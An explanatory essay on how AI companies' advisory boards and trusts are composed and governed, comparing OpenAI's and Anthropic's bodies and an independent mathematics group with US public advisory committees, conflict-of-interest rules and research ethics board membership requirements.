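# Composing AI advisory boards for legitimacy, viewpoint diversity and real influence

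## What AI companies' advisory boards are and what they are for

An advisory board is a group, mainly of outsiders, that gives a company advice it is free to reject. AI companies have set up several to advise on ethics, safety and the effects of their products. OpenAI announced the members of its mental health board, the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, in October 2025, while it was adding parental controls to ChatGPT and changing how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

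Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* names the council's eight original members. David Bickham studies young people's social media use at Boston Children's Hospital. Mathilde Cerioli is chief scientist of a nonprofit concerned with AI and children, Munmun De Choudhury works on computing and mental health at Georgia Tech, and Tracy Dennis-Tiwary is a psychologist at Hunter College who also makes digital games for mental health. David Mohr runs a centre for behavioural technology at Northwestern, and Robert K. Ross is a former paediatrician who later headed a California health foundation. The other two were Sara Johansen of Stanford and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford. By June 2026, OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) no longer listed Johansen and Przybylski, and it gave no reason for their departure.

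OpenAI wants the council to help define and measure well-being, set priorities and design safeguards, according to *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). A separate network of more than 250 physicians does detailed clinical work, such as testing how ChatGPT answers, while the council deals with broader questions, such as how the chatbot should behave in sensitive conversations. The council can advise on product, research and policy, but "OpenAI remains accountable for the choices we make". That is fair, since it stops the company from blaming its advisers later, but it also means the council could not stop a release even if all eight members opposed it.

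Neither announcement includes a charter, meaning written rules on a board's task, members, powers, funding and closure. OpenAI promised to share what comes out of the work, which is much weaker than a duty to reply. Such a duty would require the company to answer advice publicly by a deadline and explain any refusal.

### Bodies that resemble advisory boards

Companies use "board", "council" and "committee" loosely, so a body's name is a poor guide to its power. The governing board is the company's board of directors, which can legally bind the company and delegate some of its work to committees. One such committee is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which has the final say on whether new models are released, Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. An outsider who joins such a committee becomes a director and is therefore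 no longer an outsider.

A trust can also have power over a company's board. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says its Long-Term Benefit Trust selects members of the board, so the trust influences products through the people it picks.

Outside evaluators examine a company's systems and report what they find, whereas an advisory board can give opinions without testing anything. Evaluators' work can be valuable even if they never say what the company should do. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models' alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its developers intend), its safeguards and its monitoring. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover the assessors' conflicts of interest and the timing of publication.

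### Two specialist councils

Companies want very different things from their advisory boards. Anthropic (2025) announced an eleven-member National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council in August 2025. Its members, listed in Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors*, include the former senators Roy Blunt and Jon Tester, a former deputy director of the CIA, a former acting secretary of defense, and two former heads of the US nuclear weapons agency, one from the first Trump administration and one from Biden's.

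The council's task is to help Anthropic find and develop "high-impact applications" in fields like cybersecurity and intelligence analysis, deepen its partnerships with government, and support standards for responsible use. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* describes the council as a way for Anthropic to secure its place in a lucrative market. The announcement doesn't really contradict that view, because although members support standards and could warn the company against a bad project, most of their task is to help Anthropic do more of this work.

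The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) began as an OpenAI proposal but was set up outside the company. In September 2026 OpenAI had a backlog of unpublished mathematics from an internal model that had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The company approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They declined and organised their own because they "didn't want to have any special relationship with OpenAI", Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard said in The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026). AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that they reached this decision in agreement with the company.

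The group has nine members, among them Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, all winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. The members are unpaid, publish their recommendations and will advise any AI company whose models matter to mathematics. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group and provides technical and legal support. OpenAI accepted that members may criticise it in public, offer unsolicited advice and change the group's membership without the company's consent, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *OpenAI рассказала, как будет работать с независимой группой математиков*. OpenAI also specified that the mathematicians would not advise on how to develop its internal mathematical models.

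The table sets these bodies side by side as they stood in late 2026.

| Body | Members | Task | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Council on Well-Being and AI (OpenAI) | Eight researchers and clinicians at launch, six by June 2026 | Well-being, sensitive conversations, safeguards | Advice only |
| National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council (Anthropic) | Eleven at launch, mostly former officials and senators | Government applications, partnerships, standards | Advice only |
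| Advisory Group on Mathematics and AI (independent) | Nine mathematicians | How AI companies release mathematical results | Advice only, to any company |
| Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI) | Members of the governing board | Safety of new models | Final say on releases |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Anthropic) | Trustees | The company's public-benefit mission | Selects directors |
| Embedded assessors (OpenAI) | Four research organisations | Assessing alignment, safeguards and monitoring | Reports findings |

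### Legitimacy, influence, capture and viewpoint diversity

A board has legitimacy when people accept, with good reason, that it is entitled to speak or decide on a matter. It has influence when it changes what the company does. A board can easily have one without the other, as the mathematicians came close to showing within a month.

AGMAI had a decent claim to legitimacy because it asked mathematicians what responsible release would look like and got more than 600 replies. But Hairer (2026) acknowledged in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that nine people are not a representative sample of a discipline with strong and varied opinions, that the companies can ignore the group, and that they will try to spin whatever it says.

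AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published on 29 September, first asks AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models. For companies that continue, it recommends citing earlier work properly, depositing papers in a repository that no AI company controls, publishing the prompts and estimated computing cost, and disclosing how many comparable problems the model failed to solve. It also recommends that these companies pay for the work of understanding the results, with existing nonprofits deciding where the money goes.

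A week later OpenAI released its results and wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on this advice. It published many of the proofs in a form that a computer can check, along with ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of computing time and statistics on the problems attempted. It also promised to fund workshops. But it put the papers in its own GitHub repository, saying it was still exploring community-hosted alternatives, and argued that testing internal models on mathematics was important and should continue.

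The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) accused OpenAI of claiming legitimacy from the group while ignoring its central premise. The accusation seems right about the request to stop, which OpenAI refused, but too harsh about the rest, because OpenAI did much of what the group had asked. It is harder to say how much the group influenced OpenAI, which might have published checkable proofs anyway. OpenAI's own statement that it listened can't settle this. The request OpenAI refused was also close to the subject on which it had said it wanted no advice.

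Anthropic's trust may be the opposite case, a body with real power that some people distrust. Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) objects that four trustees elect most of the company's directors and that one of the trustees, Richard Fontaine, runs a leading national security think tank. Fontaine also sits on Anthropic's national security council. One opinion piece in a socialist magazine is weak evidence of public opinion, but it shows that the power to choose directors doesn't guarantee acceptance.

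The worry behind the objection is capture, which happens when a board comes to serve the interests of those it is meant to check or those who appoint it. Fontaine helps choose the directors who oversee Anthropic, and he also helps Anthropic find uses for its models in national security. An unaffiliated member has no job, family or financial tie to the institution under review, so he would not count as one on either body. Such a tie is grounds for suspecting capture, but proving it would require finding a decision that the trust made differently because of the tie. Anthropic justified his appointment by saying that his government experience would help the trust deal with AI's growing effect on security.

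Viewpoint diversity means differences in members' values and beliefs on the questions before the board. It is distinct from demographic diversity and from disagreement on unrelated questions. Anthropic's security council includes Republicans and Democrats, who would presumably disagree about taxes or abortion, but the council's task presupposes that an AI company should work with defence and intelligence agencies.

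Widening the range of views on a board can make people less willing to accept it. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) recount in *How to design an AI ethics board* that Google appointed a council in 2019 with two members whom many people found objectionable. Staff petitioned to remove them, and Google closed the council a week after announcing it.

### Five design questions

Failures like Google's were part of the reason for the paper. Schuett and colleagues wanted to give AI companies a toolbox, and they divided the design of a board into five questions:

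- **What are its responsibilities?** A board could advise the directors, oversee model releases, help to assess risks, review how the company manages them, interpret its ethical principles or hear from whistleblowers.
- **What is its legal structure?** It can be a separate legal entity with a contract, or a part of the company.
- **Who sits on it?** This covers how members join and leave, how many there are, what they know, how many hours they give and whether the company pays them.
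- **How does it decide, and do its decisions bind the company?** Voting rules belong here, and so do the conditions under which the directors may override the board.
- **What resources does it need?** Money is the awkward part, since pay can affect members' independence.

A separate entity is more independent and can bind the company through its contract, which is why the three expect few companies to agree to one. It may also get information later. A board inside the company knows more about what is going on, but senior management can disband it. In 2023 the three knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. If a company defies a board that binds it by contract, the worst legal consequence is liability for breaking the contract.

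All this is a good list of options, with arguments, but it doesn't test which options work. Schuett and colleagues think that binding boards are "likely more effective", which is plausible, but their view is based on reasoning, and they have no outcomes to compare. They report that most boards have between 10 and 20 members, but this only describes what companies have done, and two of the five boards they counted had already shut. They also ask how a board might reduce risks to society, but leave open whether the public would accept it.

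### Public bodies as a comparison

AI companies have had few boards, and most of those are young. Three kinds of public body have a longer record.

National bioethics commissions advise governments on matters such as embryo research and end-of-life care. Governments or parliaments create them, for example by executive order in the United States and by an act of parliament for Germany's Ethics Council. They are much like company advisory boards in that experts usually have a large share of the seats, the recipient can reject the advice, and a new US president can let the old commission lapse and appoint another. But governments are more accountable for rejecting advice. Commissions generally publish their reports, so an opposition party can use the ignored advice to criticize the government, and voters can remove the government. A company that rejects private advice may never have to explain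 its decision to anyone.

In the US, federal rules require a committee called an institutional review board (IRB) to approve regulated research on people before it begins. The university or hospital doing the research commonly sets up the board and appoints its members, much as an AI company picks its own advisers. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could review model releases in a similar way. However, a university may not go ahead with a study that its IRB has refused, while no US law requires an AI company to put a model before such a committee. IRBs also weigh the risks to people taking part in a study, but under federal rules they should not consider the long-range effects of applying its findings. Long-range effects are a large part of what people worry about with AI models.

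A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, chosen by lottery, who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. Governments and parliaments convene most of them, and Ireland's are among the best known. Organisers usually adjust the lottery so that the group resembles the population in age, sex and region. This gives the assembly a claim to speak for others, which Hairer admitted his nine mathematicians lacked, but the sponsor can still reject its recommendations. A company would first have to decide which population to draw from. ChatGPT has users all over the world, so an assembly in one country would leave most of them out, and OpenAI does not have an electorate to define the population, as a parliament does.

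## Who chooses the members

OpenAI picked the members of its well-being council, and Anthropic picked those of its national security council. The weakness of this usual arrangement is that a company can choose people who already agree with it and decline to renew anyone who turns out to be difficult. A board may become agreeable even without such a plan, because managers tend to think of people they know and like, and members who enjoy the work know that the company decides whether they get another term.

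Sitting members can choose the new ones instead, as the trustees of many hospitals do. Management then loses control of later appointments, but whoever picked the first members still influences who joins, because people often choose successors who resemble them. Such a board can become insular, and nobody outside it can correct that.

Splitting appointments between different bodies makes a takeover harder. In Germany, parliament proposes half of the Ethics Council's 26 members and the federal government proposes the other half, so neither can pack the council alone. But members may start to act as delegates of whoever sent them. Delegates who always vote as a bloc are also captured, in a sense, even if several blocs balance each other.

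A company could also let outside bodies nominate members. Courts, academies and research institutes nominate many of the members of France's national ethics committee. An AI company might ask a medical association to name someone for a board on health. The association would have its own interests, and if the company funds the association, the company regains some of the control it gave up.

Open application lets anyone put themselves forward. This widens the pool, but it favours people with spare time and strong opinions. Somebody has to choose among the applicants, and if the chief executive does, management still controls who is appointed.

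The US federal government has about a thousand advisory committees. A single official or office appoints most of their members, much as a company appoints the members of its own advisory board, so the government's disputes over appointments are a fair guide to what can go wrong.

### The President's Council on Bioethics

George W. Bush created the President's Council on Bioethics in November 2001 and chose its members, with the physician and philosopher Leon Kass as chair. In its July 2002 report, *Human Cloning and Human Dignity*, all 17 voting members opposed cloning to produce children, but they split over cloning embryos for medical research. Ten recommended a four-year moratorium, and seven wanted to allow the research under regulation. Bush had asked Congress to ban both kinds of cloning, so even the majority of his appointees stopped short of the permanent ban he wanted on research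 cloning.

In February 2004 the White House declined to renew two of the seven, the cell biologist Elizabeth Blackburn, who later won a Nobel Prize, and the ethicist William May. With one seat already empty, it appointed three new members: the neurosurgeon Benjamin Carson and the political scientists Diana Schaub and Peter Lawler. Critics pointed out that Schaub had publicly condemned the destruction of embryos for research and that Lawler had written against abortion. Blackburn argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the White House had dropped her because she disagreed with it.

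Kass answered the charge of stacking in the *Washington Post*. He wrote that the council was more diverse in its ethical views than any earlier national bioethics commission, and that nobody knew what the new members thought about the council's upcoming topics. The council was also turning from reproduction towards neuroscience, which called for different expertise.

He had a point about diversity, since a 10–7 split is more open disagreement than most expert panels show. The change of topic explains the choice of a neurosurgeon well, but not the choice of two political scientists, or why both departing members came from the smaller side. If the three newcomers had voted as the critics expected, a second vote on research cloning would have gone 13–5. The council never held one, so nobody can show that the new appointments changed its advice. But the White House could change the membership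 without dismissing anyone, because it could let members' two-year terms expire.

### The fetal tissue board

The next case is about choosing a whole board at the outset. Under a 1993 law, once scientific reviewers have approved a project, the US health secretary generally can't refuse to fund it on ethical grounds unless an ethics board recommends refusal. Scientists must hold between a third and a half of the board's seats, and the board must include a lawyer, an ethicist, a practising physician and a theologian. The law has no requirement about members' views.

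In 2020 the first Trump administration convened the Human Fetal Tissue Research Ethics Advisory Board to review research that used tissue from aborted fetuses. Its chair, Paige Comstock Cunningham, had once led the anti-abortion group Americans United for Life. Another member, David Prentice, worked for the Charlotte Lozier Institute, a research group that also opposes abortion. According to press reports, ten of the 15 members had publicly opposed abortion or such research. Lawrence Goldstein, a stem cell scientist, was among the few who had defended the research.

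The board considered 14 proposals and advised the secretary not to fund 13 of them. The one it supported aimed to use tissue that researchers already had to develop an alternative to fetal tissue. A dissent attached to the report accused the government of choosing a majority of known opponents to block as many projects as possible. In 2021 the Biden administration stopped convening the board.

The majority seem to have believed what they said, and a person who thinks the research is immoral ought to vote against it. But anyone who had read the list of members could have predicted the result, so the government learned almost nothing from the votes. They did give the secretary the recommendation that the law required before he could refuse the money. The professional quotas made no difference, because a lawyer, a theologian and a physician can all hold the same view.

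### The vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on who should get which vaccines, and most insurers must cover the vaccines the agency recommends on its advice. Applications for seats were open, but the health secretary made the final choice. On 9 June 2025 the secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members.

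Kennedy wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that conflicts of interest had plagued the committee and that it had become a rubber stamp for vaccines. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues (2025) later reported in *JAMA* that the share of members disclosing a conflict had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to about 5% in 2024. Members can fail to disclose conflicts, but these figures make it hard to justify removing everyone. Kennedy also gave the plainer reason that, without the removals, the Trump administration could not have appointed a majority of the committee until 2028.

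Kennedy named eight new members two days later, and one withdrew before the first meeting. Two of the others, Robert Malone and Retsef Levi, had publicly attacked the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19. In June the new panel voted 5–1, with one abstention, to recommend only flu vaccines free of thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury. By September it had 12 members. It voted unanimously to make COVID-19 vaccination a matter of individual decision, but a proposal to urge states to require a prescription failed on a 6–6 vote. In December it voted 8–3 to stop recommending a hepatitis B shot at birth for every baby whose mother tests negative for the virus. The new members disagreed on some votes, but the panel as a whole moved sharply in the direction Kennedy favoured.

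The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. In March 2026 Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Boston, suspended the appointments of 13 members and the votes the new panel had taken. He found that the groups would probably succeed in showing that the panel broke a rule on balance. His order was preliminary, so he had not yet decided the whole case.

### The "fairly balanced" rule

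The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires a committee to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work it has to do. It also requires agencies to prevent inappropriate influence by the appointing official or special interests. On paper, the balance requirement is very close to a legal duty of viewpoint diversity.

Courts have struggled to enforce the Federal Advisory Committee Act's requirement that committees be fairly balanced, because the Act doesn't specify which points of view count or how many of each would be fair. When consumer groups challenged a food safety committee in 1989, one appeal judge in Washington thought it was balanced enough, another thought it wasn't, and the third thought courts had no standard to apply. In 2008 the federal appeals court for the western states refused, for much the same reason as the third judge, to decide whether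 trade committees needed a public health representative. But in 2020 the appeals court that covers Massachusetts held that judges can review such claims, which helped the doctors who sued over the federal vaccine committee, ACIP.

Legal challenges to a board's membership do best when the imbalance is glaring. In 2020 a judge in Washington ruled against a presidential commission on policing whose members all came from law enforcement. Even then the remedy was mild, as he later allowed the government to release the commission's report provided it carried a notice about the violation.

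The Act covers only committees that advise the federal government, so it doesn't apply to an AI company's board. A company could copy the "fairly balanced" rule into its board's charter, and could improve on it by naming the disagreements the members must reflect. For example, the charter of a board on model releases might require at least two members who think the company is moving too fast and two who think users lose too much because of its caution. A judge or journalist could check that requirement more easily than whether a board is "fairly balanced."

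### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

Most of this evidence comes from single disputes, and people disagree about what each one proves. *Co-opted Boards* (Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen, 2014) looks for a general pattern in the governing boards of large American companies between 1996 and 2010. It calls directors "co-opted" if they joined after the current chief executive took office. The idea is that chief executives influence appointments even without a formal right to make them, and that directors feel some loyalty to the person who brought them in.

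Their main measure is the share of directors who joined the board after the chief executive took over. As that share rises, the chief executive becomes less likely to lose the job after poor results. The chief executive's pay also rises but is no more closely tied to performance, and the company invests more. A second measure counts only directors who are independent by the usual definition and joined before the chief executive took over. This count was a better predictor of how well boards supervised management than the usual count of independent directors. So an independent director whom the chief executive helped to choose behaves much like one who isn't independent.

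Cause and effect could run the other way, since a powerful or successful chief executive stays for a long time and the board fills with later arrivals as the years pass. Coles, Daniel and Naveen controlled for time in office. They also used the stock exchange rules that followed the Enron scandal, which made some companies add independent directors whether or not their chief executives wanted them. The pattern held, but the study covers only the firing and pay of chief executives, and nobody has done a similar study of ethics advice.

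The measure also fails at the AI companies where it would be most interesting. Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic and is its chief executive, so anyone who joined its board after the founding counts as co-opted, whether they are a fierce critic or an old friend.

### How Anthropic's trustees get their seats

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's directors, has changed how its trustees are appointed. The company's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes a press report that Anthropic's executives chose them, but in both accounts the first trustees were picked by people they were meant to oversee.

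Since then the trustees have elected new trustees, for one-year terms. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, explain that the trustees must first consult the company's directors and chief executive and consider their views. The three were Anthropic's outside lawyers and helped to write the rules, so they are a good source on what the rules are but a weaker one on whether the rules work. They present the consultation as a form of accountability that balances the trustees' independence. It also gives executives an early say in who will oversee them, and if the trustees avoid proposing anyone the chief executive would object to, that say has the same effect as a veto.

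By the summer of 2026 only one of the five founding trustees remained, the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, joined on 9 July (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*). In its announcement Anthropic stressed that trustees own no shares in the company, take none of its profits and are paid only for their time. These terms protect against the crudest kind of capture, but not against subtler kinds that come from friendship or the hope of a job.

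In October the trustees added Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist whose work helped show that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he filled one of two empty seats. Until that month he had been senior adviser on generative AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, where he helped secure access to AI models, including Anthropic's Claude. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026), his departure from that role and his appointment to the trust were announced less than three weeks apart. Stubbs still sits on the faculty's committee on generative AI. His successor as adviser, Douglas Finkbeiner, had spent the previous year on leave working with Anthropic.

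This tie does not seem very important for Anthropic. Helping to arrange a university's access to a product is a weak reason for loyalty to its maker, and Stubbs might well know the product's faults better than most. The tie may matter more at Harvard, where a member of the AI committee now has a paid role overseeing one of the companies whose models the faculty uses.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's case is more serious because within eight months he went from helping to choose Anthropic's directors to working for the chair of their board. A former justice of California's Supreme Court, he became a trustee in January 2026. On 4 August Anthropic announced that he had left the trust to become the company's first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy and relations with governments. He reports to Daniela Amodei, according to Dastin in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI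 policy*. Amodei is Anthropic's president and chairs its board, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

Nothing public suggests that he did anything improper as a trustee, and he was plainly qualified for the new job. But he was one of only three trustees in office when the trust appointed Bernanke, less than four weeks before Anthropic announced it was hiring him, and Anthropic did not include in its announcement when it first approached him. Whatever he did in those weeks, the hire does damage because every later trustee, as well as outsiders, now knows that the company may offer a senior post to a trustee it has got on well with.

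The trustees have backgrounds in global health, national security, economics and physics, but as the fetal tissue board showed, a wide range of expertise is not the same as a wide range of viewpoints. In its announcements, Anthropic praises each new trustee's judgment and experience but doesn't mention any subject on which the trustee disagrees with the company.

Who chooses Anthropic's directors matters more now that the company has filed, in October 2026, to sell shares to the public. It is likely to spend its first years as a listed company asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). Under the registration filing, the founders' company will have 50.1% of the votes on the directors whom the trust doesn't elect. That gives the governing board two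 appointers, the trust and the founders. How separate they are depends a good deal on how the trustees get their seats.

### Paul Christiano joins OpenAI's nonprofit board

OpenAI's appointment of Paul Christiano in September 2026 looks very different. Christiano, one of the best-known researchers on AI alignment, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and its Safety and Security Committee. He also became a non-voting observer on the company's board. He had already led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and served as one of Anthropic's five founding trustees.

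Paul Christiano also came from the government. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* lists him as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, where his job was to design and run tests of the most advanced models. He has since given up leading that work, but the OpenAI Foundation describes him as a current senior technical adviser at the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In that role he will take no part in anything related to OpenAI or in evaluations of any company's models.

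This broad recusal protects OpenAI's rivals, whose unreleased models he might otherwise have seen, but the government loses his help with the work it first hired him to do. It also isn't clear whether advice on general safety standards counts as a matter related to OpenAI, since those standards would affect OpenAI along with everyone else.

A company that picks its own overseers can evidently pick someone who thinks it is in danger of causing a catastrophe, as OpenAI did when it chose Christiano as a director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and warned that most people could die. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's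 safety practices.

It is uncertain whether Christiano will stay that outspoken. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of his statement, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, argued that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the commenter himself, to behave with less integrity. This is one person's testimony, though he includes himself in the charge. Recruiting critics can expose a board to their criticism, but it may also stop them from speaking out in public. Christiano suggests that the world should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, and it would be reasonable to judge his appointment the same way.

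### Terms, removal and cooling-off periods

Staggered terms, which end in different years, stop a new official from replacing every member at once. ACIP had them, and Kennedy's complaint about having to wait until 2028 shows they were working. He got around them because nothing stopped him from dismissing members early. A Democratic administration did the same in March 2021, when Michael Regan, Joe Biden's head of the Environmental Protection Agency, dismissed every member of two of the agency's scientific advisory committees.

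Staggered terms therefore do little unless the charter also limits removal to stated causes, such as hiding a conflict of interest or never attending meetings. Someone other than management should decide whether a cause exists, or the limit has no effect. These protections can leave a company stuck with a bad adviser. Investors often dislike staggered terms on governing boards because they protect poor directors as well as good ones. Supporters of strong boards would think the trade-off is usually worthwhile for an advisory board. Their view has force because advisers can't bind the company, which limits the harm a bad one can do.

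Neither protection would have kept Blackburn on, because her term had run out. A single longer term, perhaps four or five years, with no renewal would address that, since a member who can't be reappointed has nothing to gain from pleasing the appointer. Anthropic's trust instead has one-year terms, which Morley and colleagues defend as a way for trustees to re-evaluate each other often. If the duty to consult the company extends to reappointments, its chief executive can also comment on every trustee every year.

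A cooling-off period would make trustees wait before taking jobs at the company they oversee. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, an American accounting firm can't audit a listed company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm within the past year. A similar rule at Anthropic would have kept Cuéllar out of its management until August 2027. The company could promise in its charter not to hire recent trustees, which would be easier to enforce than a promise from each trustee not to take a job. Some good candidates, particularly those in mid-career, might refuse to serve on those terms. Bernanke, who is in his seventies and has already run a central bank, probably wouldn't have objected.

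## Membership rules and the record of research ethics boards

A board's charter can specify which kinds of people must have seats and who must stay out of a decision, no matter who appoints the board. American research ethics boards, or IRBs, have worked under rules like this for decades. An IRB's composition matters because the board can stop a study. Researchers have recorded, interviewed and surveyed IRB members.

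### What the US rule requires

The main rule is section 46.107 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), which covers research that the US health department conducts or supports. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a very similar rule for studies of drugs and medical devices.

Clause (a) requires at least five members with varied backgrounds. Together they must know enough to judge the institution's usual research, and they must understand the relevant law, professional standards and the institution's policies. The clause mentions race, gender, culture and "sensitivity to such issues as community attitudes". A board that regularly reviews research on children or other vulnerable people must consider including someone with experience working with them, but it can usually decide against it. For research on prisoners, another section of the same regulations requires the board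 to include a prisoner or someone who represents prisoners. Clause (a) does not address members' opinions, so it does less for viewpoint diversity than the "fairly balanced" rule does on paper.

Clause (b) requires at least one member whose main concerns are scientific and at least one whose main concerns are nonscientific. Guidance from the health department (HHS) classifies people by whether their training, background and occupation would incline them to view research as a scientist does.

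Clause (c) requires one member who is not otherwise affiliated with the institution and has no immediate family member who is. Former employees and close friends of the staff can qualify.

Clause (d) bars a member with a conflicting interest in a project from taking part in its review, except to give information that the board asks for. This is sensibly stricter than a ban on voting, because a respected colleague can settle a question in discussion before anyone votes. The clause doesn't define a conflicting interest. Clause (e) lets the board invite outside experts, who may not vote.

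Section 46.108 of the regulations requires a list of members that shows each one's ties to the institution, including employment, shares and paid or unpaid consulting. It also requires that a majority of members, including at least one nonscientist, be present to review a study, and that a majority of those present approve it. However, one experienced member can review some low-risk studies without a meeting.

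### A valid meeting with no outsider

Suppose a hospital appoints the smallest board the rule allows. Four members work for the hospital: a cardiologist, a pharmacologist, a psychologist and a statistician. The fifth is a retired teacher who lives nearby and fills two required seats, as the nonscientist and as the unaffiliated member. A meeting needs three of the five members, including a nonscientist, so the board can't meet without her.

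Now suppose the hospital replaces the statistician with its own lawyer. The board looks more varied, but the lawyer also counts as a nonscientist, so the cardiologist, the pharmacologist and the lawyer can hold a valid meeting by themselves. All three work for the hospital, and any two of them can approve a study. The board's decisions would still be valid if the teacher missed every meeting for a year.

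The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, confirms in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) that a board must have an unaffiliated member but can vote without that member present. The University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences tells its researchers in *Who, exactly, needs to be in attendance* that a meeting can go ahead without the chair but not without a nonscientist. Boards can easily close the gap by requiring an unaffiliated member to attend every meeting, which was among the practices GAO collected from university and hospital boards.

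An office of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) decided that one person may fill both seats. Klitzman, in *Institutional Review Board Community Members* (2012), argues that this may defeat the purpose of the rule, and he seems right. The teacher isn't a scientist, so she can notice when a consent form is unreadable, and the hospital doesn't employ her, so she can say so freely. If she fills both seats, the board loses both of these separate advantages when she is ill.

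### What outside members do in meetings

The most direct evidence comes from recordings of 17 board meetings at large medical research centres, which Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012) made for *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards*. They also interviewed 15 unaffiliated members, whom boards usually call community members, and 152 other members and staff.

Boards commonly assign each study to one or more members who read it closely and lead the discussion. Community members rarely had the leading role and were hesitant to take it. As second or third reviewers, they participated less than others in the same position, although they were more likely to raise confidentiality. When the study was assigned to someone else, they played a much greater role and focused on what the consent form told participants.

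This work is useful because a patient who misreads a consent form may agree to something she would have refused. But Lidz and colleagues concluded that community members mostly supplied a nonscientist's view and did not really represent a community. All 17 meetings included a community member, so the recordings can't show how boards behave without one.

In 2000 Sengupta and Lo interviewed 32 unaffiliated and nonscientist members of 11 boards. According to Klitzman, 88% had occasionally felt intimidated and disrespected by the scientists, and 78% wanted more education for the role. About 72% had advanced degrees and the members had served for an average of 8.4 years, so one would not expect them to be timid. Sengupta nevertheless described their experiences as generally positive in *IRBs’ lay members want more education, respect*. Both descriptions can be true, because "occasionally" covers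 anything from one rude remark to a regular problem.

*Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH*, a later survey, found more positive experiences. It covered 28 nonscientists, of whom 89% responded. They said they contributed actively and other members listened to them, according to *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research*. Nearly three-quarters thought reviewing the consent document was their main duty, and two-thirds thought they represented the community's views. Some were affiliated with NIH, which may have made them more comfortable than an outsider would be.

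All these surveys probably miss the unhappiest members, because people who feel useless or humiliated are likely to leave before a researcher contacts them. One chair told Klitzman that the board had had "a few disasters, though they don't last very long".

### Whom the outsiders represent

Klitzman interviewed 46 people from 34 institutions between 2007 and 2009. All but seven were chairs, directors or administrators, so his study is mainly about how the people running boards see their outside members. Many interviewees were unsure who these members ought to be, or whether they should represent anyone. Boards often found outside members by word of mouth, and those members tended to be well educated and retired.

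Some of his examples seem to conflict with the purpose of the rule. One community member had been the board's administrator and then its chair, and was now the office manager of a small research company whose studies the board reviewed. She could count as unaffiliated because she had no current job at the institution, although clause (d) ought to keep her out of any decision about her employer's studies. Another chair was pleased that clergy on the board praised studies in church and helped to recruit participants. Klitzman points out that this can create a conflict of interest, since the same people are supposed to protect participants from bad studies. A third board relied on an American Indian member to represent a community and later learned that the member knew little about its culture.

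Klitzman cites earlier interviews by Emily Anderson with 16 members from 11 institutions, who were also unsure whom they represented and wanted more respect from their colleagues.

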